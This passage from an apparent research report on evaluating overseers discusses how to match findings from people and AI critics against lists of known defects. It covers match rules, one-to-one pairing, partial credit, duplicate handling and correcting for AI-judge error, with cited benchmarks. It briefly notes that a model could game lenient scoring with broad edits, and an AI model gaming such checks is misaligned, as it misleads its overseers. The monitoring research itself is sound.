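The next three rules require a person or an AI model to understand the finding. The first asks whether the finding describes the same flaw as the entry. It accepts different wording and rejects findings that point to the right line for the wrong reason. Its main weakness is that a vague entry can match vague findings. If the entry were just "the monthly totals are wrong", a matcher could fairly accept "check the monthly totals" from someone who had found nothing. The rule also rejects the finding that the totals exceed the number of trips in the raw data, although the overseer who reported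 it has noticed something real and useful.

The same-cause rule, like the root-cause question in *PROBE*, counts that finding as a match if the double counting explains the excess. The matcher can't determine this by comparing the two texts alone, so it relies on the consequences recorded in the entry.

A complaint about a broad cause can also match many listed defects. Suppose proper data checks would have revealed six of the ten bicycle defects. "The agent did not validate the data" then names a cause of all six, and a generous matcher would give an overseer a recall of 0.60 for that one sentence. The matcher can prevent this by asking whether correcting each flaw would also correct the other. Correcting the midnight error would not make the data validated, so the broad complaint and the listed defect are different flaws.

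Asking whether the reported flaw and the listed flaw would lead to the same correction is useful when one line contains two defects, because their corrections usually differ. But this test rejects a report from an overseer who noticed that overnight trips are counted twice and wrongly suggested deleting them. It can also accept a report from an overseer who noticed nothing, since "replace this function with a well-tested library" might well fix the double counting by luck.

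How much a bad remedy should matter depends on how the review will be used. If a programmer will investigate each finding, the most important thing is that the overseer identified the flaw. If a coding agent will carry out the suggestion without further checks, deleting all the overnight trips replaces one error with another. Researchers can record both whether the flaw was identified and whether the remedy was sound, but they should decide in advance which one counts towards recall.

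### Turning human reviews into tests

Zhang and colleagues judge a review tool's comments by running tests instead of comparing texts. Their benchmark, c-CRAB, starts from comments that human reviewers made on real code changes. An AI model turns each comment into a test that fails on the original code and passes on the version in which the developers addressed the comment. The review tool then comments on the original code, a coding agent revises the code using those comments, and the researchers run the test on the revised code. In the keyboard example, Codex's comment had a BLEU-4 score of zero, but the revision based on it passed the test.

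The approach requires defects that a program can check for. The researchers began with 1,313 comments and kept the 595 that raised a specific, verifiable issue. They obtained working tests for 481 of these. Finally, they gave the coding agent each human comment and discarded the test if the agent couldn't produce a change that passed it. That left 234 tests from 184 code changes.

| Review tool | Comments written | Behavioural tests passed (of 42) | Structural tests passed (of 192) | All tests passed |
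|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,336 | 38.1% | 30.7% | 32.1% |
| Devin | 1,344 | 31.0% | 23.4% | 24.8% |
| PR-Agent | 524 | 38.1% | 19.8% | 23.1% |
| Codex | 324 | 38.1% | 16.1% | 20.1% |

Human reviewers score 100% on this benchmark only because the last filtering step removed every human comment that didn't lead to a passing change. A comparison between people and AI critics would therefore need new human reviewers, whose comments went through the same coding agent as the AI critics' comments.

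The behavioural tests run the code and check what it does. The structural tests, 82% of the total, inspect the source text for a particular change, which makes them close to a same-correction rule. Codex ties for first on the behavioural tests while making about a quarter as many comments as Claude Code, yet it comes last overall. There are only 42 behavioural tests, so the tie could be due to chance, but the type of test does affect the ranking.

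Zhang and colleagues give an example of a structural test that rejects a correct observation. A developer had added a database field limited to 200 characters, and a human reviewer asked for a field type with no limit. Claude Code warned that 200 characters might be too few for long names and suggested either allowing 400 or documenting the limit. The test checks for the unlimited field type, so the revised code failed. An AI judge that compared the two comments classified them as raising the same concern.

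The researchers consider the test right and the judge wrong, because a 400-character limit doesn't solve the underlying problem. That is reasonable for measuring how useful a review is, but the judge's answer is better for studying whether overseers notice defects, because Claude Code had noticed the limit and explained why it was a problem.

An overseer who noticed nothing can also get credit from tests. A coding agent that reads "check the statistics" might find the midnight error by itself. Testers can estimate how often this happens by running the agent with no comments and seeing which tests pass anyway. They should also try a few equally vague comments, since being told that something is wrong could make the agent look harder.

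The agent receives all of a tool's comments together, so we can't tell from a pass which comment was responsible. The method therefore measures something like recall but can't measure precision. It is also of little use for written reports, because a test can check how a program counts trips but not whether a report was right to compare a summer month with a winter month.

### Asking for one score or one match at a time

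Most studies that match by meaning now use an AI model as the matcher, but the amount of text it compares at once can vary. At one extreme, the model reads the whole critique and the whole reference and returns an overall score. At the other, it reads one finding and one defect and answers yes or no to whether they match.

Wang and colleagues take the overall approach. They train AI models to compare two answers to a question, write a critique and choose the better answer. Because these models often choose correctly for bad reasons, the researchers also reward critiques that resemble a human's. GPT-5 mini calculates an F1 score for the overlap between the core arguments of the model's critique and the human's. The model gets the extra reward if the score is above 0.5 and it chose the right answer.

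The researchers tested versions of this on 49 critiques that they had labelled as correct or incorrect. With GPT-5 mini as the matcher, the F1 score for core arguments gave the right verdict on 42, and the F1 score for all arguments on 38. When the same model judged the critiques without seeing the human reference critique, it was right on only 24. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the three figures were 45, 42 and 36. The human reference helped a lot, while dropping minor points added only three or four correct verdicts.

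The verdict on a whole critique can be correct even when some of the individual matches are wrong. If the true F1 is 0.9 and the model's matches give 0.6, the verdict is still correct because both are above 0.5. That may be good enough for a training reward, but comparing protocols requires the actual counts, because an error of 0.3 is as large as many of the differences between protocols.

Sun and colleagues found a large advantage for asking smaller questions. They compared MetaCritique's F1 score, which is built from separate judgments about each unit, with a single rating from 1 to 7 that GPT-4 gave to the whole critique. For critiques written by models, the F1 score had a correlation of 0.886 with the human scores, compared with 0.390 for the single rating. For critiques written by people, the correlations were 0.841 and 0.508. But the comparison favours MetaCritique, because the human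 scores came from people answering the same questions about the same units. The single rating was also a general one, so the experiment doesn't show how well GPT-4 would have done if asked directly for an F1 score.

The better argument for separate questions is that people can check the answers. A person can check in seconds whether the finding about overnight trips matches the midnight defect, and the testers can later use the answers to recompute the score under a different rule. If the model gives only an F1 of 0.62, nobody can tell which match it got wrong.

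With ten listed defects, asking about every pair takes 50, 300 and 120 questions for the three bicycle protocols, or 470 in all. Longer lists of findings give the matcher more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly accepts 1% of the pairs that don't match, the critic will get about three false matches on average, and the person alone will get about half of one.

MetaCritique's recall step uses one compromise: it asks about one reference unit at a time but shows the model the whole critique, which would need only ten questions per protocol. *FLAWS* uses another, giving its judge both lists at once and asking for a verdict on each quoted passage. For comparing protocols, showing the matcher one finding together with the whole reference list seems a good choice. This takes 47 questions for the bicycle example, produces a separate decision for every finding, and lets the matcher choose between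 two similar defects instead of accepting both.

### A match rule that a study could adopt

For a study of whether overseers notice defects, the same-flaw rule is the best basis, with additions for vague findings and for findings that report only a consequence. A written version could read:

A finding matches a listed defect if it states a specific fault and that fault is the mistake recorded in the entry. Differences in wording don't matter, and neither does a missing or slightly wrong location if the description makes clear which mistake the overseer means. A finding that points to the right place but gives a different reason is not a match. Nor is a finding that would apply equally well to the same work with only this defect corrected. The suggested correction doesn't affect the match, but the scorer should record separately whether it would work. If a finding describes only a consequence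 listed in the entry, the scorer should record it as "consequence only". For every match, the scorer should copy out the words in the finding that identify the mistake.

The third instruction excludes vague findings, which would still apply after the flaw was fixed. "Check the statistics" fails because it would still apply after someone corrected the midnight error. The same test works for omissions. "The paper does not explain how it calculated its main measure" stops being true once someone restores the missing sentence, whereas a stock request for more detail about the methods could apply to either version. If the defect was planted, the matcher can read the original passage in the clean copy instead of imagining a corrected version.

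Under this rule, the overseer who reported the ride on both days and the one who reported the overnight trips both found the midnight defect, although the matcher would record that deleting the trips is the wrong correction. The finding about missing end times doesn't match because it gives the wrong reason. The finding about the monthly totals is "consequence only", and the researchers have to decide before scoring how much credit that earns.

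## Partial matches, duplicates and one-to-one pairing

Once the matcher has decided which findings match which defects, testers turn those decisions into counts. This is simple if every match joins one finding to one defect, but three common cases are harder:

- **One finding covers two defects.** An overseer writes in a single comment that the bicycle analysis counts overnight trips twice and compares a summer month with a winter month.
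- **Several findings repeat one defect.** An AI critic reports the double counting at line 40, again beside the monthly totals and once more in its summary.
- **A finding catches only part of a defect.** The rule that drops trips shorter than five minutes corrupts three tables, and an overseer notices only that one of the tables looks too low.

Splitting and merging the entries carefully beforehand makes these cases rarer, but some always remain.

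### Finding the largest set of pairs

The usual solution is one-to-one pairing, in which each finding and each defect can belong to at most one pair. Each pair counts as a true positive, each unpaired finding as a false positive, and each unpaired defect as a false negative.

The score then depends on which pairs the testers choose. Suppose finding 1 matches defects A and B, and finding 2 matches only A. If a program pairs finding 1 with A, it has no match left for finding 2, so there is one hit. If it pairs finding 1 with B, it can pair finding 2 with A, so there are two hits. With no other findings or defects, precision and recall are both 0.50 in the first case and 1.00 in the second, although the matcher's decisions are the same.

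A "greedy" program repeatedly accepts the pair that looks best among those still available and never undoes a choice. *SWE-PRBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI code review, starts this way, sorting the confirmed pairs by a score and accepting them from the top down. Greedy pairing always finds at least half as many pairs as the best arrangement, because each pair it accepts can block at most two pairs from that arrangement. But some protocols can lose more hits than others. A critic with 30 overlapping findings could lose several, while a person whose four findings each match a different defect loses none.

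Maximum bipartite matching avoids the loss. ("Bipartite" means that every pair joins a member of one group to a member of another, here a finding to a defect.) One way to do it is:

1. Draw a line from each finding to every defect it matches.
2. Take the findings one at a time. If a finding has a line to an unpaired defect, pair them.
3. If other findings have taken all its defects, check whether one of those findings could move to a different defect. That may require another finding to move, and so on. If a chain of moves ends at an unpaired defect, make the moves and pair the new finding with the defect they free.
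4. If no chain works, leave the finding unpaired and go on to the next.

In the example, the program first pairs finding 1 with A. Finding 2 also needs A, so the program moves finding 1 to B. Once the program has gone through every finding, no other arrangement has more pairs.

Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, use maximum matching to score AI agents that search software for security vulnerabilities. They let an AI judge link one finding to several listed vulnerabilities, because findings and entries are sometimes too vague to identify a single match. The matching step then credits each vulnerability at most once. *Evidence-Grounded Constraint Checking in Construction Documents* (2026) uses the same kind of matching without an AI judge. A reported defect is a possible match if it contains at least two phrases from a listed defect's entry, or one if the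 entry has only one.

Testers can also pair first and judge afterwards. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) asks AI models factual questions whose answers are lists. It pairs the model's items with the correct ones to maximize total word overlap, then has an AI judge check only those pairs. For a critic with 30 findings and a list of ten defects, the judge would check ten pairs instead of 300. Pairing by shared words makes sense for names and dates but is risky for defects, because shared wording is a poor guide to whether a finding describes a given defect. If the program pairs a correct finding with the wrong defect, the judge never sees the right pair, so the finding counts as a false positive and its defect as a miss.

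### Counting findings and defects separately

Instead of pairing findings and defects one-to-one, a scorer can let matches overlap and count correct findings and found defects separately. A finding is correct if it matches at least one defect, and a defect is found if at least one finding matches it. *PROBE* (Paina et al.) defines precision and recall this way. The table compares the two methods on a list that contains only defects A and B.

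| Review | One-to-one precision | One-to-one recall | Separate precision | Separate recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One finding covers A and B | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Three findings all report A | 0.33 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Counting each defect separately is fairer to an overseer who covers two defects in one finding, because one-to-one pairing records one of them as missed.

The same problem arises in medicine when two doctors divide up their observations differently. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) compares AI-written radiology reports with reference reports. In one example, the reference has a single finding for fluid around both lungs, while the AI report has one for each lung. One-to-one pairing would leave one of the AI's findings unmatched and count it as an error. *RadMatch* puts all three findings in one group, so the AI report isn't penalized for the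 split.

Letting one claim match several defects rewards very broad claims. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) compares an AI model's edits to a faulty program with a list of known corrections, and lets one edit cover several corrections if the program then passes its tests. A model could exploit this by rewriting the whole program, so the researchers search for the smallest part of each edit that still passes, and limit how many extra lines can earn credit. Critiques can't be tested this way, so the match rule has to exclude broad complaints like "the agent did not validate the data".

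Separate counting also inflates precision when findings are repeated. The person with the critic made 12 findings, and six matched. If they copied one correct finding six more times, their precision under separate counting would rise from 0.50 to 12/18, or 0.67. Under one-to-one pairing it would fall to 6/18, or 0.33, even though every copy is true.

Mixing the two methods is worse than using either alone. Guo and colleagues use the number of matched comments as the numerator of both precision and recall. Taken literally, if three comments match the same defect on a list of two, their formula gives a recall of 3/2, or 150%.

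One-to-one pairing is better when testers have split the findings and the list by the same rule. It also provides the single count of true positives that the count form of F-beta needs. Separate counting is better when the findings and the list are split differently and this is hard to fix, as with free-text reports. F-beta should then be calculated from precision and recall.

### Keeping duplicates out of the false positives

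A duplicate wastes some of the reader's time but doesn't mislead them, so it makes sense to put duplicates in their own category, as Conde and colleagues do. In the copying example, precision stays at 6/12, or 0.50, and the testers report six duplicates beside it.

Duplicates become more common when evaluators combine several runs of the same AI system. Conde and colleagues combined three runs of each agent on software with 108 known vulnerabilities and removed repeats by matching the findings to the list of vulnerabilities. Strix, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, nearly doubled its recall and stayed fairly precise. PentAGI, another agent on the same model, lost so much precision that its F-beta score (beta = 0.5) fell below its average for single runs.

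Matching findings to a reference list identifies repeats only of listed defects. If a critic makes the same false claim in three runs, the claim matches no entry and will be counted as three errors. Testers also need to compare the unmatched findings with each other, or combining runs will make the critic look less accurate than it is.

### How much a partial match should count

Testers can count a partial match as a hit, a miss or half a hit, or they can report whole and partial matches separately. In the bicycle example, the person alone matched four of the ten defects, and the person with the critic matched six. Suppose all four matches made alone cover the whole defect, but only two of the six made with the critic do.

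| Treatment of partial matches | Recall, person alone | Recall, person with critic | Higher recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit | 4/10 = 0.40 | 6/10 = 0.60 | Person with critic |
| Miss | 4/10 = 0.40 | 2/10 = 0.20 | Person alone |
| Half credit | 4/10 = 0.40 | (2 + 4 × 0.5)/10 = 0.40 | Tie |
| Reported separately | 0.40 whole, 0.00 partial | 0.20 whole, 0.40 partial | Depends on the reader |

The reviews are identical in every row. If W is an overseer's number of whole matches and P its number of partial ones, two overseers tie when the credit for a partial match is:

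break-even credit = (W₁ − W₂) / (P₂ − P₁)

The break-even credit here is (4 − 2) / (4 − 0), or 0.5. Anyone who thinks a partial match is worth more than that would prefer the person with the critic. If the break-even credit is below 0 or above 1, the credit given to partial matches can't change which overseer has the higher recall.

Partial matches commonly get half credit. *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026) scores each point in a human review as 1, 0.5 or 0, depending on whether the AI review covers it fully, partly or not at all. But the half is arbitrary, and other scales are just as easy to defend. *Where Research Ideation Begins* (2026), which scores AI-generated lists of a research paper's limitations, gives 1.0 for a specific match, 0.6 for a match on one facet and 0.2 for a match on the general category. In its worked example, a model's three predictions match three of four listed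 limitations, one at each level. Recall is (1.0 + 0.6 + 0.2)/4, or 0.45. It would be 0.25 if only specific matches counted and 0.75 if all three matches got full credit.

Partial credit can also change the pairing. Suppose finding 1 is a specific match for A and a facet match for B, and finding 2 is a facet match for A. Pairing finding 1 with B and finding 2 with A earns the most credit, 1.2 in total, but includes no specific matches, even though finding 1 identified A exactly. *Where Research Ideation Begins* avoids this by repeating the pairing with only specific matches when it calculates specific recall.

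Some studies base credit on a measurement instead of using fixed amounts. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) tests whether AI models can find places where a formal version of some mathematics departs from the original. It gives credit in proportion to the overlap between the model's marked passages and the reference passages. A variant gives full credit once the overlap covers at least half of each passage. Both methods work only when overseers highlight text.

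Corbière and colleagues judge differences between matched findings by their consequences instead. If a difference would change how doctors manage the patient, they count it as an error. If all the differences are minor, the match is partial but counts fully towards precision and recall. This test also works well for defects. Suppose an overseer notices one of the three corrupted tables. The finding achieves most of what a full match would if anyone who investigated it would quickly discover the exclusion rule and repair all three tables, but not if they would probably patch only that one.

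A partial match is still a true statement about the work, so testers who count it as a miss for recall shouldn't also count it as a false positive. Counting partial matches as false positives would cut the precision of the person with the critic from 0.50 to 0.17 (2/12).

Two simple checks can catch mistakes in this arithmetic. First, true positives and false negatives should add up to the length of the list for every overseer, so a partial match that adds half to one must add half to the other. Second, adding findings can't lower recall if the match decisions stay the same. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) reports results that fail both checks. It compared AI models on 150 code review samples and counted a partial match as half a true positive. The two counts add up to 336 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 341 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, though both models reviewed the same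 samples. Combining Haiku's findings with Sonnet's lowered recall from 0.293 to 0.226. Haiku's lead in F1 was only 0.365 to 0.343, small enough that inconsistent counting could matter.

### VeriPhy's matching protocol

Reporting whole and partial matches separately is the safest option because readers can then decide how much credit a partial match deserves. *VeriPhy* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) does this in a test of AI critics that look for flaws in AI-generated videos. For each of 1,500 videos, a person compared the video with its prompt and recorded every place where the video failed to show what the prompt asked for. This gave 2,582 flaws, each listed with the prompt words it violated and an explanation.

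The researchers excluded flaws that were only audible and drew a sample of 150 clips with 306 flaws. One clip with two flaws produced no measurement, which left 149 clips and 304 flaws. Their protocol has five steps:

1. The critic finishes its review before any matching begins, so the matching can't influence it.
2. An AI judge that is not part of any tested critic compares the annotator's sentence with the critic's. The verdict is a whole match if they describe the same defect, a partial match if the critic identifies at least one aspect of a compound defect, and otherwise a non-match.
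3. Maximum bipartite matching chooses among the whole and partial matches, using each finding and each flaw at most once.
4. The program records every flaw as whole, partial or missed.
5. If the judge gives no usable answer, the program tries again. If more than 2% of the flaws still have no usable outcome, it stops without reporting a score.

With 304 flaws, the program stops at the seventh failure. Otherwise, failed verdicts could be counted as misses without anyone noticing. That would be especially unfair if one protocol's reviews caused more failures than another's, perhaps because they were longer.

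Xu and colleagues compared their critic, VeriPhy, with question decomposition, an existing method that turns the prompt into yes-or-no questions about the video. The last three columns show recall with full, half and no credit for partial matches.

| Critic | Whole | Partial | Missed | Full credit | Half credit | No credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriPhy | 191 | 37 | 76 | 75.0% | 68.9% | 62.8% |
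| Question decomposition | 125 | 39 | 140 | 53.9% | 47.5% | 41.1% |

VeriPhy wins under every treatment. It has 66 more whole matches and only two fewer partial ones, so the break-even credit would be 33.

VeriPhy's lead over a much simpler method is less certain. When the researchers gave the underlying AI model the prompt and all the frames in a single request, it found 222 flaws, counting whole and partial matches, only six fewer than VeriPhy. If fewer than 31 of the 222 were partial matches, the simpler method had more whole matches than VeriPhy.

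Partial matches also matter more for some kinds of flaw than others. Of the 37 flaws where a video showed the wrong number of something, VeriPhy matched ten fully and eight partially, so its recall was 27% without the partial matches and 49% with them. For garbled on-screen text, it fully matched 21 of 25 flaws and had no partial matches.

Testers who adopt this protocol should add a rule to choose, among the arrangements with the most pairs, the one with the most whole matches. Suppose finding 1 is a whole match for flaw A and a partial match for flaw B, while finding 2 is a partial match for A and a whole match for B. Two arrangements give two pairs, one with two whole matches and the other with two partial ones, and maximum matching alone treats them as equally good.

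The test has other limits. Every clip contains at least one flaw, so Xu and colleagues say they can't measure precision directly. Instead, they report that 26% of VeriPhy's 871 findings matched a recorded flaw, compared with 29% of the 557 from question decomposition. Those percentages are the number of pairs divided by the number of findings, so a correct finding that repeats another lowers them. Only one person annotated each clip. The researchers also developed VeriPhy on this sample, so its recall on new clips could well be lower.

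### Different match questions for recall and precision

So far, a single decision about whether a finding matches a defect has counted toward both recall and precision. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *The Coverage Selection Gap*, argue that the two rates need separate questions. They had AI models write checklists for reviewing documents in mergers and acquisitions, and compared these with checklists by senior practitioners. For recall, they checked whether each expert item was covered by any generated item. For precision, they checked whether each generated item corresponded to any expert item. Their recall prompt requires the two items to raise the same issue about the same subject and call for the same action, while their precision prompt is about whether the generated item is useful.

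The direction also affects which pairs the judge evaluates. One task had 478 generated items and 58 expert items, or 27,724 possible pairs. To limit the number of judgments, the program sends the judge only the six generated items most similar to each expert item. If ten generated items state the same requirement, at least four never reach the judge. This doesn't hurt recall, which needs only one match, but those correct items would count as wrong when calculating precision. For precision, the program therefore picks the six expert items most similar to each generated item. Together, the two searches need at most 3,216 judgments.

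The same distinction helps with compound defects. For example, the overseer noticed that one table looked too low but didn't find the exclusion rule behind it. For recall, this finding identifies the recorded defect partly at best, but it counts as correct for precision because it reports something wrong with the work. If the matcher gives only one yes-or-no answer, either recall is too high or precision is too low.

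With two prompts, the judge can accept a pair in one direction and reject it in the other. Karkehabadi and colleagues count a match from the recall side towards precision too, and use the precision prompt only where the recall side found no match, so the second prompt can raise precision but never lower it. They no longer have the full text of the precision prompt, and nobody checked the judge's decisions by hand, so it is hard to say how much the wording affected their results. Testers who use two prompts can check this by running the same sample of pairs through both and counting how often the answers differ.

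## Checking the matcher and correcting for its errors

A matcher can accept a pair that doesn't match (a false match) or reject one that does (a missed match). False matches raise an overseer's recall and precision, and missed matches lower both. If either error is more common for one protocol than another, it can change the ranking, so people need to check a sample of the matcher's decisions.

### Choosing which pairs to check

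Most pairs of a finding and a defect have nothing to do with each other, so a simple random sample would contain very few accepted matches. Testers should instead draw separately from the pairs the matcher accepted, the pairs it rejected and the pairs it never saw. The last group exists whenever a program shortlists pairs first, as when Karkehabadi and colleagues sent their judge only the six most similar items. In an invented study with 10,000 pairs, people label 100 from each group:

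| Group | Pairs | Errors in 100 labelled pairs | Estimated errors in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 400 | 10 false matches | 40 |
| Rejected | 1,600 | 5 missed matches | 80 |
| Never compared | 8,000 | 1 missed match | 80 |

The matcher agrees with the labels on 284 of the 300 pairs, or 95%, but it found an estimated 360 true matches and missed an estimated 160, or about 31% of the total. Half of those 160 are extrapolated from a single labelled pair. The 95% confidence interval for the never-compared group runs from about 2 missed matches to more than 400, so that group needs a much larger sample than the others. Testers can save some effort by concentrating on defects that got no match at all, because a missed match lowers recall only if no other finding is credited with the same defect.

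The people who label the pairs shouldn't know which protocol produced a finding or what the matcher decided. Testers can mix the findings from all protocols and remove names and numbering, though the style of an AI critique may still reveal the protocol. At least two people should label some of the same pairs, because a disagreement with the matcher could be the labeller's mistake. Testers should report false and missed matches separately for each protocol. *CODEREVIEWBENCH* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.6% agreement between experts and an AI judge, but an overall figure like this can't show which protocol benefits from the errors.

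Many studies report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. Kappa can be high even if every disagreement favours the same protocol, because it doesn't account for which protocol each disagreement affects.

A check by Zubeldia and colleagues shows how large the hidden bias could be. A panel of three AI judges decided whether each review had found each planted error. For one astrophysics paper, one of the researchers made the same decisions without seeing the panel's verdicts or knowing which system had written each review. The researcher and the panel agreed on 127 of 132 decisions (kappa 0.914). In all five disagreements, the panel gave credit and the researcher did not, so the panel's detection rate was 34.8%, compared with the researcher's 31.1%.

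That difference is small when it is spread over 12 reviewing systems, but each system accounts for at most 12 of the decisions. If all five disagreements had concerned the same system, its detection rate would have been more than 40 percentage points too high, and kappa would still have been 0.914.

### Why long critiques collect more false credit

Even a matcher that treats every finding alike can favour a protocol that writes more findings. Consider a defect that a review missed. None of the findings reports it, so any match with it is false. If the matcher wrongly accepts each of these pairs with probability e, it correctly rejects one finding with probability 1 − e and all n findings with probability (1 − e)^n. The review therefore gets credit for the missed defect with probability

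false credit = 1 − (1 − e)^n

| Findings (n) | e = 0.005 | e = 0.01 | e = 0.02 | e = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 23% |
| 12 | 6% | 11% | 22% | 46% |
| 30 | 14% | 26% | 45% | 79% |

Suppose a person submits 5 findings and an AI critic submits 30, both truly report four of the ten bicycle defects, and e is 0.02. On average, the matcher falsely credits the person with about 10% of the six missed defects and the critic with about 45%. The person's measured recall is then 0.46 on average and the critic's is 0.67, although both have a true recall of 0.40.

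This effect is easy to underestimate because e is a share of the pairs that don't match, and there are many of them. In the invented study above, e was only 40/9,480, or about 0.4%, but 10% of the accepted matches were false.

The formula assumes that the matcher's mistakes are independent and equally likely for every pair. Real mistakes probably cluster. If the critic's 30 findings are ten claims made three times each, and the matcher treats the copies alike, the chance of false credit falls from 45% to 18%. Vague entries on the reference list also get more false matches than precise ones. If e is 0.04 for half the defects and zero for the rest, the average chance for 30 findings is 35%. The formula is a rough guide to the size of the problem, so testers should measure the actual rate.

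One-to-one pairing limits false credit because each finding can earn credit for only one defect. In the example, four of the person's five findings have a true match, so the person can gain at most one false credit, and the person's average false credit falls from 0.58 to about 0.12. The critic has 26 findings without a true match, so its average falls only from 2.7 to about 2.5. Measured recall is then about 0.41 for the person and 0.65 for the critic. Pairing makes both figures more accurate but slightly widens the gap between them.

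### Correcting measured recall

Testers can remove this bias, on average, if they know how often the matcher gives credit in each situation. Let s be the share of truly reported defects that get credit, and let f be the share of missed defects that get credit. If R is the true recall, then

observed recall = R × s + (1 − R) × f

The first term is deserved credit and the second is false credit. Solving for R gives

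R = (observed recall − f) / (s − f)

If s is 0.9, f is 0.1 and the observed recall is 0.66, then R = 0.56/0.80 = 0.70. The corrected figure is higher than the observed one because the matcher's missed matches lowered recall by 0.07, while its false matches raised it by only 0.03. The result is an estimate for the whole protocol and doesn't show which matches were wrong.

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. Several recent papers apply it to AI judges. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives it in the form above and notes that it assumes the judge is better than random guessing, which here means s is larger than f.

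Testers must estimate both rates for each protocol. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that testers can reuse one set of human labels for several systems only if they assume that the judge behaves the same way on all of them. This assumption could hold for single pairs but fail for whole reviews. If e were 0.02 for every protocol, f would still be about 0.10 for a review with 5 findings and 0.45 for one with 30.

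The next table compares two protocols in another invented study, first with shared rates (s = 0.90, f = 0.10) and then with each protocol's own rates.

| Protocol | Observed recall | Corrected with shared rates | Own s | Own f | Corrected with own rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI critic alone, 30 findings | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Person with critic, 12 findings | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.67 |

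The critic leads until each protocol is corrected with its own rates. Correcting with shared rates cannot change the order, because every observed recall goes through the same linear formula. The critic's s is also a little higher, because when the matcher overlooks the finding that reports a defect, it may mistakenly credit one of the other 29 findings.

To estimate s and f, people read a sample of reviews from each protocol and decide which listed defects each review reports. Testers then compare these decisions with the matcher's. If the defects are planted, clean copies provide an easier check on f. A review of a clean copy can't report the planted defects, so testers can match it against the planted list and count every credit as false. This works best if overseers report roughly as many findings on clean copies as on altered ones.

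### Where the correction fails

The correction also magnifies random error. The critic's s − f is only 0.47, so an error in its observed recall roughly doubles in the corrected figure. Errors in s and f matter too. If testers estimate the critic's f from 50 missed defects, that alone gives its corrected recall of 0.53 a 95% margin of about ±0.14, roughly the size of the gap between the two protocols. Four times as many labels would halve the margin. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in s and f, and a way to allocate the human labels to shorten it.

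The correction formula cannot fix the scores of a matcher that almost never gives credit. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines AI judges that look for defects in conversations with transactional AI agents. In its main batch, the judge flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. When the observed rate is zero, the formula gives zero or a negative number, whatever the error rates are.

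The same paper warns against mixing units. It estimated the judge's sensitivity from patterns of defects but calculated the observed rate from conversation turns, so it describes the resulting three- to sixfold correction as only an order-of-magnitude illustration. The equivalent mistake in defect matching is to use error rates for pairs in a formula that needs rates for whole reviews. With e = 0.02 and 30 findings, that would mean using 0.02 for f instead of 0.45.

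### How closely AI matchers agree with people

The choice of matching method greatly affects accuracy. In *From Static to Dynamic*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced MCR-Bench, a benchmark of 2,269 multi-round code reviews. Before scoring any models on it, they compared eight automatic measures with human judgments. Four senior developers labelled a random 10% of the models' review comments for how many of the listed defects they identified.

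Two of the measures, BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L, are based on shared wording. CodeFuse-CR-Bench also uses BLEU-4. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that two texts have in common. In the "scoring" method, an AI model rates a comment for usefulness, relevance and clarity. In the "hit-or-miss" method, it checks whether the comment identifies a particular listed defect. The table shows agreement with the developers as a quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

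| Measure | Agreement with developers |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.21 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.27 |
| Scoring, Gemini 3 Pro | 0.55 |
| Scoring, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.58 |
| Scoring, GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.60 |
| Hit-or-miss, Gemini 3 Pro | 0.67 |
| Hit-or-miss, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.70 |
| Hit-or-miss, GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.73 |

The worst hit-or-miss judge did better than the best scoring judge, so the question put to the judge mattered more than the choice among these three models. This is partly because the developers were labelling hits, and a clear, relevant comment can still miss the listed defect. The result is a good reason not to substitute word overlap or general quality ratings for matching.

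Even with a kappa of 0.73, the judge's errors could affect a close comparison. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-5.2 Pro to judge seven models, including GPT-5.2. Claude Haiku 4.5 came first with an F1 of 0.551, and GPT-5.2 came second with 0.542. A slight difference in how generously the judge scored these two models could reverse their order, and a kappa for the whole sample isn't enough to rule this out.

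High agreement on one method's output may not carry over to another's. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, tested four methods for describing the kinds of question that an AI model tends to get wrong. OpenAI's o3-mini rated how well each description matched each known failure pattern, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its ratings were very close to a human judge's, with an average difference of 0.051 and a weighted kappa of 0.838. (The same ratings give 0.744 if the penalty rises in proportion to the disagreement instead of its square.)

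However, Stringham and colleagues made this check only on the simplest of the four methods, which prompts GPT-4o to find what the model's mistakes have in common. That method also did best on most of the tests. The agreement figures can't show whether o3-mini was equally accurate on the other three. The scoring rule adds another risk. For each known pattern, it takes the highest rating any description receives, so a method that produces more descriptions has more chances of an undeserved high rating, just as a longer critique has more chances of a false match.

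*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports the two kinds of error separately. GPT-5.4 decided whether comments from different reviews of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, it recognised 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3 of the other 94 as similar. The study then used these rates to correct the share of similar pairs among 65,704 pairs, and included the rates' uncertainty in the confidence intervals.

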